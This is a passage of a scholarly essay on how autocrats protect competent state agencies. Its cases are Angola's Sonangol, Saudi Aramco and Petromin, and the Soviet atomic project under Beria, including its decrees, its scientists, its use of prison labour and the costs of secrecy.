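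An agency can also shape national policy by being stronger than other agencies in the same government. Britain's Labour governments of 1964 to 1970 set up a Department of Economic Affairs to pursue industrial policy, but it failed against opposition from the Treasury and the Bank of England. In Uganda, the central bank and the finance ministry nearly always win their arguments with the National Planning Authority. Foreign donors invested heavily in these two institutions, which control spending and prices, and much less in the ministries for industry, trade and agriculture.

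### The problem of choosing successes

Most studies of pockets of effectiveness start with an agency known to be good and look for what made it so. This method cannot separate causes from coincidences. Even if every successful agency had an expert head and a separate budget, many failed agencies that nobody studied might have had them too. Such a study would show the rulers of Angola and Uganda as strong patrons, but not how many other agencies they had favoured to no effect.

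Hickey's team reduced the problem by choosing agencies whose performance had gone up and down, which let them compare good and bad years under otherwise similar conditions. They still chose mostly from agencies that experts had rated highly. They also followed Roll's rule that a pocket must respect human rights and the law, so they left out armies that some experts had ranked near the top. This is a serious omission for anyone interested in autocracy, since a ruler may care more about an effective army than about low inflation.

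A fuller approach measures good and bad agencies together. Taylor's *State capacity, politicization and why it matters in Brazil* describes a dataset that combines personnel records for 300,000 federal civil servants with electoral court data to estimate the capacity and political autonomy of Brazil's 95 most important agencies. Hickey notes that most developing countries lack the records for such an index, so researchers depend on expert opinion, which can change slowly. The Bank of Uganda kept its reputation for excellence until the middle of 2018, almost six years after its officials mishandled the first of the three bank closures.

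## State companies in Angola and Saudi Arabia

An autocrat may protect a competent organisation for private gain, as with Angola's national oil company, Sonangol. By the late 1980s civil war and central planning had ruined most of the country's industries, yet a World Bank team found Sonangol's managers experienced and competent. In *Business success, Angola-style*, Soares de Oliveira (2007) traced how this came about, mainly through ten interviews with current and former senior company officials. He concludes that Sonangol's competence served the president and a small circle around him. Most Angolans gained little from it, whereas the Bank of Uganda at least gave the public stable prices when it worked well.

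### How Sonangol was set up

In mid-1975 Portugal was about to leave Angola, and three nationalist movements were fighting over the country. The left-wing MPLA, which held the capital, formed a small commission to look after oil. Percy Freudenthal, a businessman whose family had long known the MPLA's leader, Agostinho Neto, ran it with a lawyer, an engineer and a few other experts. Official policy was still to expel the foreign oil companies. But most trained people were fleeing, and the leadership could see that oil would soon be almost its only income. It needed that income to pay for the war and for the Cuban troops defending it.

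The commission first had to bring back Gulf Oil, the American company that produced most of Angola's oil and had left in November 1975. It assured Gulf that the new government would be businesslike, while Nigeria hinted at retaliation against Gulf's interests there if the company stayed away. By March 1976 Gulf had paid the MPLA its outstanding royalties, although Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, opposed it. The commission also took over a Portuguese-owned oil company, mainly to get its building and staff. The parent company in Lisbon agreed to count employees' years in Angola towards promotion and pensions at home, and many stayed permanently.

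When Sonangol opened in June 1976, it limited itself to granting concessions, regulating the industry and collecting taxes, and left exploration and production to foreign companies. Angola had few experts, so Sonangol concentrated them on negotiating contracts and hired outsiders for whatever it could not do well. Algeria's state oil company and an American consulting firm, Arthur D. Little, advised it and trained its staff, although the United States did not recognise Angola's government. Neto reportedly questioned the use of "imperialist" advisers but gave way when he heard that the Algerians thought well of them.

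This arrangement survived nearly three decades of civil war. Cuban soldiers with Soviet weapons guarded American oil installations against rebels backed by the United States. In 1993 the rebels held about 80 per cent of the country, but most of the oil was offshore and production continued. Output rose from 120,000 barrels a day in 1982 to 511,000 in 1989 and about 1.4 million in 2006. Sonangol had only four chief executives in its first thirty years. One of them owed the post to his seat in the party's politburo and his good relations with the president, but he left the technical staff alone.

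### What the president gained

José Eduardo dos Santos was president from 1979 to 2017. During the 1980s, power moved from the party to the officials and businessmen around him, and Sonangol's good reputation among foreign bankers became very useful to them.

From the middle of that decade, Angola borrowed from Western banks against oil it had not yet pumped. Because the banks took repayment in oil, Sonangol had to represent the state in these deals. The loans usually went through offshore companies with their own reserve funds and protection against falling oil prices, and many banks shared each loan. Lenders therefore ran little risk, yet they charged the state very high interest. The loans gave the president's circle money that no ministry or parliament could check, and officials and middlemen took commissions. Soares de Oliveira reports that these parallel finances at times included up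 to half of the country's yearly oil revenue. The International Monetary Fund calculated that $4.22 billion had disappeared between 1997 and 2002. The government blamed poor accounting, but the campaign group Global Witness argued that people who could manage such complicated offshore deals could also keep proper accounts.

Sonangol also helped to buy weapons when the war resumed in 1992. Later it set up dozens of joint ventures with foreign companies and gave well-connected Angolans opportunities to profit from them. This kept the elite on the president's side and made it hard for independent businesses to grow rich enough to support a rival. Sonangol's competence made dos Santos safer because the company used it to control who could become rich.

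Hickey cites Sonangol as an example of predatory protection, but it was also a pocket of effectiveness because it was good at its official job of negotiating contracts and collecting revenue.

### Why the rest of the state did not improve

The government tried to build a similar company for diamonds, ENDIAMA, and failed. Diamonds are easy to carry away, and hundreds of legal and illegal operators dug for them, whereas Sonangol dealt with a few large foreign firms. Corruption and a shortage of trained people also contributed to the failure. Attempts to run the state airline well only partly succeeded. Sonangol's former managers started companies, but these mostly depended on political connections.

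The loans made matters worse because the money bypassed the finance ministry and the central bank, making both less important. *The political economy of banking in Angola* describes a similar outcome in private finance, where banks grew quickly during the oil boom but lent little more to people outside the elite.

Soares de Oliveira regards the neglect of public services as a political choice. Angola had money and at least one capable organisation, its state oil company, yet it ranked 160th of 177 countries in the United Nations' human development index. The company's success shows that the president could protect competent people from interference when he wanted to, but he rarely wanted to outside oil and the security forces. The company had only 5,000 employees, so its success does not prove that the government could have staffed schools and hospitals across a country at war.

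### After dos Santos

In 2007 Soares de Oliveira expected Sonangol's way of working to last. He argued that any new ruler would probably come from the existing elite, which agreed that the company was worth keeping intact. The next ruler did come from that elite, but dos Santos interfered with the company before leaving office. In June 2016, when low oil prices had left Sonangol short of money, he put his daughter Isabel, a wealthy businesswoman, in charge, three months after announcing that he meant to retire. The timing fits the theory that rulers value loyalty more as their hold on power weakens, but a father's wish to provide for his family would explain it just as well.

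João Lourenço, of the ruling MPLA, became president in September 2017 and dismissed Isabel dos Santos as head of Sonangol in November. Angolan prosecutors later charged her with offences connected with her time at the company, which she denies. In 2019 Lourenço's government transferred the power to grant oil concessions from Sonangol to a new agency and began a programme to sell many of Sonangol's side businesses. These changes reduced a conflict of interest that Soares de Oliveira had described, in which Sonangol awarded oil rights while holding stakes in oilfields, but they need not have reduced politicians' control over the industry. *The political economy of partidarização within the postcolonial state in Angola* (Wanda, 2022) argues that the MPLA's hold on state institutions has changed form several times as power shifted within the country.

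### Saudi Arabia's two oil companies

Saudi Arabia allows a closer comparison because two national oil companies developed there under the same royal family, and only Aramco worked well. Hertog's *Petromin* (2008) covers the history of the other company. Aramco began as an American-owned company with the right to produce most of the kingdom's oil. The government founded Petromin in 1962 to handle oil and minerals outside Aramco's area, and intended it to replace Aramco one day.

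Petromin was a state agency whose budget the government approved each year. Its governor, Abdulhadi Taher, was clever and well educated. He planned refineries, steelworks, glass factories and mines, but few of them got far. Many of his employees seemed underqualified, and some observers suspected that he would not tolerate subordinates who were too able. If they were right, Taher faced the same loyalty-competence trade-off inside the agency that a dictator faces.

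The oil minister, Ahmad Zaki Yamani, protected Taher, and King Faisal protected Yamani. After a nephew assassinated Faisal in March 1975, Crown Prince Fahd decided that Yamani's circle had too much power. He created a ministry of industry, chose a young man to run it and gave it Petromin's petrochemical plans. The new team abandoned or renegotiated all these projects. In 1976 it founded SABIC, a petrochemicals company with a small management staff, its own capital of $2.8 billion and, later, private shareholders who owned 30 per cent. SABIC became highly profitable. Fahd acted at least partly to weaken a rival group of officials, so SABIC's competence was a by-product of a struggle for patronage.

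From 1972 the Saudi government bought Aramco in stages from its American owners, and by 1980 it owned the whole company. The Americans had trained Saudis for senior posts, partly to give them a reason to keep the company intact. Ali Naimi, who became Aramco's president in 1983, had worked there since he was 11 and had studied in the United States on a company scholarship. The Saudi managers fiercely opposed a merger with Petromin. Fahd, by then king, eventually left Aramco's structure almost unchanged and let it keep control of its operating revenue. In 1993 he gave it most of what remained of Petromin's business, and the 12,000 employees there had to pass tests or leave.

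### When oil monarchies leave companies alone

Hertog (2010), in *Defying the resource curse*, asks more generally how several Gulf monarchies came to own profitable, well-managed companies when economists expected oil states to run them badly. He argues that the country must have no history of populist mobilisation, in which rulers win mass support by promising jobs and cheap goods, and that the ruler must have real freedom to decide economic policy. Under these conditions, a king can tell a company to make money without having to ask it to employ his supporters.

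Good Authority's *Can there be good Middle Eastern state-owned enterprises?* (2015) draws a similar contrast. The military rulers of Egypt, Syria and Libya took over companies as part of a revolutionary programme and used them to keep the population quiet. The Gulf dynasties wanted to preserve the existing social order, and their oil companies had spent decades under foreign management before the state bought them.

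Hertog's earlier study compares the national oil companies of several large exporters:

| Company | Takeover of foreign oil assets | Political interference | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco (Saudi Arabia), ADNOC (Abu Dhabi) | Cooperative | Low | High |
| PDVSA (Venezuela) | Cooperative | Varied over time | Varied over time |
| Petromin (Saudi Arabia), Pertamina (Indonesia), NNPC (Nigeria) | Cooperative | High | Low |
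| KPC (Kuwait), NIOC (Iran), PEMEX (Mexico), Sonatrach (Algeria) | Hostile | High | Low |

Kuwait supports the argument about populism. It is a rich oil monarchy like its neighbours, but populist groups gained influence over its oil company. However, as with elite unity in the African studies, a researcher may be more likely to find political interference in a company already known to perform badly.

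Petromin is a harder test because it had the same rulers, oil and quiet public as Aramco. Both of Hertog's conditions held, but Petromin still failed. The conditions therefore make it possible for a ruler to protect a good company, but they do not ensure that he will. Hertog attributes the difference to the quarrels and judgement of a few princes and officials. Fahd's judgement was uneven. He protected Aramco and SABIC, but he also took a personal interest in Petromin's refinery at Rabigh, which ran years late and far over budget.

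Organising a state business as a company was also not enough to make it effective. Samarec, which the government created in 1988 to take over Petromin's refining, had more freedom to hire and spend than Petromin, and reportedly used that freedom to rent 600 Lexus cars. It also had to sell petrol at home for little more than the cost of production. Its chairman begged King Fahd to raise the price. But Fahd faced organised opposition for the first time in his reign after the Gulf War of 1991, and he lowered the price instead. Samarec soon went bankrupt. Even a monarchy without a populist past may use a state company to please the public once it fears them.

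### What ties the managers to the ruler

Sonangol's founders belonged to a very small educated class in the capital, and many were relatives or friends of the party's leaders. After a failed coup in 1977, the government is thought to have killed tens of thousands of people, but it left the company's senior officials alone. Most senior managers in later years also had money to lose, because they held interests in businesses that Sonangol's power protected from competition. They told Soares de Oliveira that they wanted less patronage, but they did not expect to compete in an open market themselves. In Egorov and Sonin's terms, the reward for loyalty was high and few rivals could have offered more.

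Saudi managers were commoners in a state that princes controlled, and they depended on royal patrons. Yamani had become rich through gifts of land from Faisal and was known worldwide as the face of Saudi oil, but Fahd still dismissed him in 1986, and Yamani heard the news on television. His rival and successor, Hisham Nazer, had attached himself so closely to Fahd that detractors called him "Hisham Abdul Fahd", or Hisham, servant of Fahd.

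A foreign education might loosen such ties, because a petroleum engineer with an American degree can find work elsewhere. A ruler can probably tolerate this risk, since an unhappy engineer who moves to Houston is a loss to the company but not the threat that a general who stays and plots may be. Aramco's American-educated managers did act together, and Hertog thinks they would have caused a political crisis if the king had forced them to merge with Petromin. But they were defending their company and made no claim on political power.

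Skilled managers could also expect to keep their jobs under a new ruler. Soares de Oliveira thought that a new Angolan president would probably keep the senior technical staff, because nobody could replace them. Zakharov's argument implies that such people will be only weakly loyal, but a ruler can tolerate that more easily in a geologist than in a chief of police.

### Foreign partners and a measure of success

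Foreign companies supplied much of the competence in both countries. In Angola they found and pumped the oil. In Saudi Arabia they left behind a working organisation, and Hertog doubts that the Saudis could have built one like it from nothing. Foreign companies also gave rulers a reason to behave predictably, since an oil company that expects a government to break its contract will invest elsewhere. One oil executive told Soares de Oliveira that Sonangol had earned unusual trust by keeping virtually the same team for twenty years.

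The president's circle did not use the money with the same discipline. When BP decided in 2001 to publish the bonus it had paid for an oil concession, Sonangol threatened to expel the company from Angola. Foreign firms tolerated such treatment because the oil was valuable and their contracts were safe.

State oil companies are easier to supervise than most public bodies because they bring in revenue. A president who knows nothing about geology can see whether the money has arrived, and foreign partners and lenders keep their own figures. He would find it much harder to tell whether a ministry of education was doing well.

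But revenue is a crude measure of competence. Aramco's net profit of about $111 billion in 2018 was nearly twice Apple's, but much of it was due to the richness of the kingdom's oilfields. The OECD's *State-Owned Enterprises in the Middle East and North Africa* (2013) notes that Gulf state companies have often received subsidised inputs and exemptions from regulations, which raise profits without improving management. High oil prices can also hide waste for years. Petromin's refining projects became an obvious embarrassment only after oil income fell in the 1980s. Hertog reports that Aramco could expand its production capacity by itself, which is better evidence of its competence because he says no other national oil company could do so.

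### Whether oil makes success too easy

Oil money alone is unlikely to explain these successes. Petromin had billions of dollars to spend, and the state oil companies of Nigeria, Indonesia and Algeria had large revenues, yet all four performed poorly. Money attracts people who want to steal it or use it to hand out jobs, so a rich company needs more protection than a poor one.

Suriname's state oil company, Staatsolie, developed with much less money around it. Hout (2013), in *'Confidence in our own Abilities'*, attributes its success partly to skilful managers and partly to politicians' lack of interest. Politicians considered oil marginal until the late 1990s because bauxite and Dutch aid brought in far more money. In 1997 and 1998, a government short of cash tried to take control of the company. It dismissed the supervisory board and tried to remove the managing director, but the company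 rallied public support and defeated the attempt. Suriname was a democracy by then, and a dictator might not have given way.

The objection is stronger if it is about the oil industry itself rather than the money. Foreign firms want oil enough to work even in a country at war, so a ruler can buy most of what an oil company needs from them. The work can take place offshore or in a closed compound, and its results are easy to count. Angola's diamond company lacked several of these advantages and failed under the same president. Sonangol and Aramco are therefore weak evidence about projects that no foreign company will help with, such as building a nuclear weapon.

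## The Soviet atomic project under Beria

The Soviet Union could not buy an atomic bomb abroad, so it had to build one with its own scientists and whatever its spies and soldiers could bring home. It tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Joseph Stalin made the work his top priority. He put the project under Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police since 1938, knew no physics and distrusted physicists.

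### A small project before Hiroshima

Soviet physics was strong before the war. Many of the people who later built the bomb came from one Leningrad institute, headed by Abram Ioffe, as the historian David Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). In 1941 two physicists from this circle, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The German invasion that June stopped their work before they could publish.

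In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a secret British report that also found a bomb feasible. Nobody in Moscow acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Beria suspected that his British spies were sending him false information. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, and Igor Kurchatov, another physicist from Ioffe's institute, took charge of it in early 1943.

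Kurchatov struggled to get people and equipment because the country was at war and every organisation had more urgent orders. In a letter to Beria of 29 September 1944, he contrasted the enormous effort abroad with the "completely unsatisfactory" position at home. Beria took over the project from the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, at the end of that year, and the work sped up a little. Even so, in May 1945 he and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project employed about 1,000 people at the time, perhaps fewer.

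After Hiroshima, the same scientists, under the same director, could ask for almost anything. Chernyshev (2025), a scientist at the Sarov weapons laboratory, argues that an earlier decision would have saved little time because the country had no uranium. This argument is partly circular, since a government that badly wanted a bomb would have looked for uranium sooner. But much of the ore the project eventually used lay in parts of Europe that the Red Army reached only at the end of the war.

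### The decree of 20 August 1945

Two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), the small group that had run the country during the war, created a nine-member Special Committee to oversee everything from uranium mines to the finished bomb. Stalin signed the decree as chairman of the Defense Committee, and Beria chaired the new committee. Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were its only physicists. The other members were Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's closest political colleagues; Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Gosplan, the state planning agency; Boris Vannikov, who had run munitions production; Mikhail Pervukhin, who ran the chemical industry; Avraamy Zavenyagin, who supervised mining for the secret police; and V. A. Makhnev, who had gone to Berlin with Zavenyagin that May to look for German atomic scientists.

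Proposals went first to a Technical Council, where eight of the eleven members were scientists. The new First Main Directorate, under Vannikov, managed the laboratories and factories. The clauses that separated the project from the rest of the state were short.

| Clause | What Stalin ordered | What the project gained |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The Committee could give binding instructions to other agencies and take proposals straight to Stalin. It had its own staff and an account at the State Bank. | Ministries could not hold up its requests in the usual channels |
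| 7 and 8 | The Committee decided how much money, labour and material the Directorate needed. Gosplan had to put these amounts in its plans and open an office to help. | It did not have to bargain for supplies |
| 9 | Its spending went into the budget as "Special Expenditures", and it did not have to register its staff with finance officials. | Few people could work out how big it was |
| 11 | Nobody could interfere in its work, or ask about it, without special permission from the State Defense Committee. | Inspectors and rival ministries had to stay out |
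| 12 | The Committee had ten days to recommend which institutes and factories the Directorate should take over. | It could start with working organisations |
| 13 | Beria supervised all foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs. | One man could compare stolen information with the scientists' results |

Money alone bought little in a planned economy. Factory managers also needed Gosplan to allocate steel, lorries and workers, for which they all competed. Clause 7 reversed the normal procedure by obliging the planners to meet the project's requirements. Voznesensky helped set these requirements as a member of the Committee and had to meet them as head of Gosplan. His deputy, N. A. Borisov, gave up all other duties to run the new office in Gosplan and also became a deputy head of the Directorate.

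Stalin's officials applied the same secrecy to the decree. Only five men received the full text. The finance commissar received only clause 9, and the heads of the intelligence services received clause 13. Kurchatov and Kapitsa were not on the distribution list, although they sat on the Committee.

Chernyshev points out that the Committee's decisions had no legal force of their own. Its members drafted government decrees, Stalin signed them, and ministries received their orders about a week later. The process was very fast, but it worked only because Stalin continued to sign the decrees. Getúlio Vargas had protected his favourite Brazilian agencies in a similar way.

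A minister could still refuse to cooperate. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, describes a dispute over heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. In March 1946 Zavenyagin obtained an order that moved this work to an institute of the secret police. Pervukhin was angry and barred the new plant from all of his chemical ministry's sites, even though he was on the Special Committee. Zavenyagin had to build it in Norilsk, in the far north, where impure ammonia from a local coke works filled the equipment with foam. The plant started up late, in 1952, and never ran reliably.

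### Finding and keeping the scientists

At the end of 1945 the country's main physics institutes had just over 340 physicists, about 140 of whom worked on nuclear questions. With so few to choose from, Beria relied on people whom other physicists had already picked. Ioffe had recommended Kurchatov in 1940, calling him the best expert on the problem and praising his organising skill in building a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Kurchatov was not yet one of the country's most admired physicists, but the project needed an organiser. New university departments then trained specialists, producing about 1,200 graduates a year for the Directorate by 1950.

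Khariton, who headed the bomb laboratory from 1946, would have looked very suspicious in an ordinary security check. He was Jewish and had a Cambridge doctorate, Lenin had exiled his father, and his mother lived in Jerusalem. *Secrecy and State Capacity* (Harrison 2017), an economic historian's review of research in Soviet archives, gives a later example of such checks. In 1972 the secret police in one Lithuanian city held 128 pieces of compromising information on 79 people in senior posts. Only three concerned their recent behaviour, and most of the rest concerned their families or events at least twenty years earlier. Beria could evidently overlook such a record in someone he could not replace.

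Stalin received Kurchatov on the evening of 25 January 1946, with Molotov and Beria present. In his notes (1946), Kurchatov recorded that Stalin told him to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for cheap methods. Stalin also said that the state could afford to let several thousand people live "better than very well", with their own cars and country houses. But the conversation also covered Ioffe, Kapitsa and two other leading physicists, and doubts about whom these men were really working for. A second translation of the notes, *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946), has Stalin advising against quick and crude work, whereas the first has him asking for it. The first makes more sense because it includes his remark that great inventions such as the steam locomotive all started out crude.

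The rewards were generous and depended on results. A decree of March 1946 promised a million roubles, a Stalin Prize, nomination as a Hero of Socialist Labour and family privileges to the leader of a team whose method of producing plutonium went into industrial use. An ordinary first-class Stalin Prize carried 150,000 roubles.

Many of the scientists lived in closed cities, secret towns that outsiders could not enter without permission. Khariton's laboratory was in one called Arzamas-16, now Sarov. In The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, the scientist Zhores Medvedev quotes Andrei Sakharov, who worked there on the hydrogen bomb, describing a modern research institute combined with "a large prison camp". Prisoners built the laboratories and the scientists' houses. After about 50 tried to escape, the authorities brought in prisoners with shorter sentences. These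 prisoners knew where the city was, so the authorities exiled them to Magadan, in the far east, when their sentences ended. Isolation also kept the physicists away from Stalin's possible rivals.

Most of the scientists were free employees, unlike the arrested engineers who worked in a sharashka, or prison laboratory. Some could decline to join, as Sakharov did a couple of times before he began work on the hydrogen bomb. But each nuclear plant had a secret police officer, known as "Beria's representative", who acted as a kind of deputy director. Khariton told Holloway that one of these officers, sitting next to him at a banquet, said he received many letters about Khariton but did not believe any of them.

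### Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria

Kapitsa was the most independent member of the Special Committee. He had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years until 1934, when the Soviet government refused to let him go back after a visit home. By 1945 he also ran an oxygen department independent of the industrial ministries, which Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, calls "his own little ministry". He had invented a cheaper way to make oxygen for industry, and when factories were slow to adopt it, he lobbied Stalin, who created the department for him in 1943.

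In August 1945 an official whose organisation Kapitsa was about to absorb wrote to Stalin, accusing Kapitsa of behaving like a monopolist. Beria read parts of the letter aloud at a government meeting and proposed making the official Kapitsa's deputy. On 3 October Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that it was time for men like Beria to learn to respect scientists, and asked to leave his administrative posts.

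Kapitsa's second letter to Stalin, on 25 November, was about the bomb. He wrote that Beria held the conductor's baton but could not read the score. Kapitsa wanted the project to concentrate on one method and find a cheaper, quicker route than the American one. He also wanted administrators' orders to require a scientist's signature. In a postscript, he asked Stalin to show the letter to Beria.

Kapitsa had objected to Beria's management and to copying the Americans, but never to the bomb itself. For that reason, David Holloway, in a 1990 essay for The New York Review of Books, rejected the view, sometimes held in the West, that Kapitsa's resignation was a moral protest against nuclear weapons. Kozhevnikov suspects that Kapitsa did not want to resign and was trying to get more power over the project.

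Later events counted against Kapitsa's advice to choose a single method. Kurchatov was pursuing plutonium and several ways of enriching uranium at once. All of them ran into trouble, and the enrichment plants delivered no bomb-grade uranium until 1951. If the project had relied on enrichment alone, the first test would have come about two years later. Kapitsa's argument about cost was stronger, because working on every method at once was a heavy burden for a poor country.

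Stalin released Kapitsa from the Committee in December 1945. The following April he sent Kapitsa a short, friendly note mentioning a possible meeting. This alarmed Beria, who asked for permission to arrest Kapitsa. Stalin replied, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." A special commission then condemned Kapitsa's oxygen process, and in August 1946 he lost both his institute and the oxygen department. He did experiments at his country house for several years and got the institute back only in 1955, after Stalin and Beria were dead. Holloway suggests that Stalin may have spared Kapitsa to remind Beria who was in charge.

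### Physics and genetics

In August 1948, with Stalin's approval, a session of the Soviet agricultural academy condemned modern genetics and endorsed the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Soviet genetics took many years to recover. Physicists had reason to fear the same treatment. Party philosophers had long attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", meaning that the theories put ideas before matter, and by the late 1940s they were also calling physicists rootless "cosmopolitans".

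Soviet physics survived ideological attacks because the state needed it. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin 1999) argues that physicists deliberately used the bomb to protect their subject. They made sure the authorities knew that nuclear physics and particle accelerators depended on the theories that the philosophers wanted to ban.

The best-known story about this comes from Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy. Beria suggested to Kurchatov that physics should get rid of relativity and quantum mechanics. Kurchatov answered that the bomb was based on both, Beria told Stalin, and a planned session against physics did not take place. Golovin told the story to the physicist Eduard Kruglyakov, who put it in a 2001 book, and Ludwik Kowalski translated it from there. In some popular versions, Stalin tells Beria to leave the physicists in peace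 because "we can always shoot them later". That line is not in Kowalski's translation, so it is safer to treat it as a legend, and Vizgin's argument does not depend on it.

Biologists could not make the same argument. A bomb designed without quantum theory would have failed in front of witnesses, but officials could blame a poor harvest on the weather or on saboteurs. The atomic project did not protect geneticists it had no use for, though it did shelter at least one, Nikolai Timofeyev-Resovsky. Soviet troops arrested him in Berlin in 1945, and he spent time in a labour camp before the secret police moved him to a laboratory in the Urals, where he led research on the biological effects of radiation.

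### How Beria checked the physicists

Beria depended on experts whose work he could not follow. In December 1946 he watched Kurchatov's team start the first Soviet reactor and asked how he could be sure it was running. On another visit, Anatoly Alexandrov showed him a piece of plutonium, and Beria asked how he knew it was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was, and Beria replied that someone could have heated it. Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it did not cool down, but Beria walked off.

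Beria could check the physicists' work against stolen American documents, which very few people knew about. Kurchatov shared some of them with Khariton but otherwise kept them to himself. Other scientists assumed that a second Soviet team was working on the same problems, and they admired Kurchatov for insights that often came from the documents. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly. Copying probably suited Beria too, because he would have had only the scientists' word that an original design was sound.

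He could also set experts against one another. According to Kozhevnikov, the project's leaders gave similar tasks to two separate groups and compared the results, perhaps because Beria wanted to keep scientists dependent on him. Oleynikov reports that fifteen organisations submitted designs for the porous membranes that one enrichment method required, and that two groups of German specialists later competed to improve on the winner. Oleynikov also writes that a team developing centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it very fast, learned in March 1948 that it would be closed unless it produced a successful experiment by 1 April, and that it succeeded on 21 March.

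The final check was the test of August 1949. The physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov had been an official observer at American nuclear tests in the Pacific in 1946. The organisers placed him a few kilometres from the Soviet explosion, and soon after the blast Beria drove up and asked him whether it looked the same as the American ones.

A bomb test is easier to judge than almost anything a central bank or an oil company does, because a faulty bomb does not explode properly however rich the country is. But Beria had to wait four years for this evidence, and he could not tell from the explosion whether other people might have built the bomb sooner or for less.

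### Spies, Germans and captured uranium

Soviet intelligence helped Kurchatov in two ways. In late 1942 he learned from the British report that a bomb was possible, which spared him years of doubt. From the end of 1944, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb in detail. He also reported that plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own, which can set off a bomb too early and spoil it unless the designers allow for this. Soviet physicists had no plutonium yet, so they could not have discovered this themselves.

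Even with the documents, the project needed good physicists to recognise which ones were genuine and important. Kurchatov did this well. He saw at once that very good physicists had written the British report, which Beria had mistrusted.

Spies could not supply the materials either. Kurchatov first gave 1947 as the date for a bomb, and Beria had to write to Stalin to explain why the project would miss it. The main difficulty was making plutonium, which is produced from uranium in a reactor. By the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium, compared with about 950 in the United States. Chernyshev concludes that intelligence mattered most until 1945 and the country's own work mattered most afterwards. That is reasonable for the design of the bomb, but he ignores the supplies taken from Germany when he writes that the country succeeded without any assistance.

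In the spring of 1945 about 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany to look for people, equipment and uranium. Khariton and Isaak Kikoin found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated the find saved a year in building the first reactor. Oleynikov calculates that German uranium was enough to fuel both this reactor, which needed 50 tons, and the first plutonium-producing reactor, which needed 150. Germany also supplied most of the electronic components that Soviet laboratories used for several years after the war.

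At a factory near Moscow, a German group under Nikolaus Riehl worked out how to turn uranium powder into pure metal for reactors. This was the most important German contribution to the first Soviet bomb, and Riehl became a Hero of Socialist Labour after the bomb was tested in 1949. Many other German specialists worked on enriching uranium and solved difficult problems, but the bomb used plutonium, so their work can have done little to speed it up.

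Oleynikov estimates that German people and materials saved the project up to five years, but this depends on a guess at how quickly the Soviet Union could have found or bought substitutes. Kurchatov's estimate of one year is easier to accept because it covers only one shipment and one reactor. The project's scientists were able, but they were solving a problem that others had already solved, with captured fuel and a stolen design, so their success is weaker evidence that a frightened and isolated team could have invented the bomb first.

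### Prisoners, radiation and a ruined country

The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and devastated the western part of the country. By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway quotes, the atomic project involved more than 600,000 people. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were mining or searching for it in the Soviet Union. At least 200,000 more worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and plants that made bombs and their materials. The project also took equipment needed for rebuilding. Its uranium mines, for example, needed mills to grind ore, and the construction ministry wanted the same mills to make cement.

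Prisoners did much of the heavy work. Medvedev writes of millions, mostly people the Germans had captured or deported and Stalin's government then treated as traitors. This is hard to reconcile with the official total of just over 600,000, even if many prisoners died or moved on before 1951. He also cites American intelligence documents on Chelyabinsk-40, the closed city in the Urals that made plutonium. According to these, about 25,000 former soldiers of General Vlasov, who had fought on the German side, were in labour battalions there in 1956, and some 60,000 convicts had worked on the site. Holloway (2004), reviewing an insider's history, *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, describes the total workforce in the late 1940s as hundreds of thousands, many of them prisoners.

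Arkadii Kruglov, an insider who had spent much of his career in the Soviet nuclear industry, accepted that the country needed a bomb as soon as possible but showed that haste had damaged workers' health and the environment. The worst known accident came later, in 1957, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Chelyabinsk-40 and released about 20 million curies of radioactive material. An Interior Ministry report from that October listed 1,007 military personnel who needed hospital treatment after radiation exposure, some with doses above 50 roentgens. The contaminated area included prison camps. When survivors applied for compensation more than thirty years later, a Russian newspaper found no former prisoners among the hundreds of applicants.

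### What secrecy cost

Soviet secrecy also wasted a lot of work. In *Costing secrecy* (2015), Harrison counted management files in the archive of the Lithuanian branch of the KGB, the later name of the secret police. Of the files opened from 1954 to 1982, 34 per cent kept track of other secret files. In 2010, protecting secrets accounted for about 3 per cent of the costs of the main American departments that handled them. The comparison is rough, as Harrison warns, because the KGB was probably more secretive than other Soviet offices and a share of files is not the same as a share of working time.

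Secrecy could get in the way of ordinary business. In 1947 Stalin introduced a law that imposed long prison sentences on officials who gave away secrets, even by accident. The location of every labour camp was secret, so a commandant ordering food or coal could no longer legally tell the supplier where to send it. Frightened officials wrote to their superiors, who held meetings for years without adopting a solution, and everyone found unofficial ways round the law. This must have affected the camps that supplied the atomic project too, although Harrison did not study them separately.

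Secrecy can also hide bad management. Harrison found that managers in the arms industry used it in the 1930s to hide their production costs from the military officials who bought their weapons. Clause 11 gave the atomic project's managers an even better opportunity, because nobody outside the project could ask them anything. By the 1980s the government had concealed its military spending so thoroughly that Mikhail Gorbachev could not find out the true figure.

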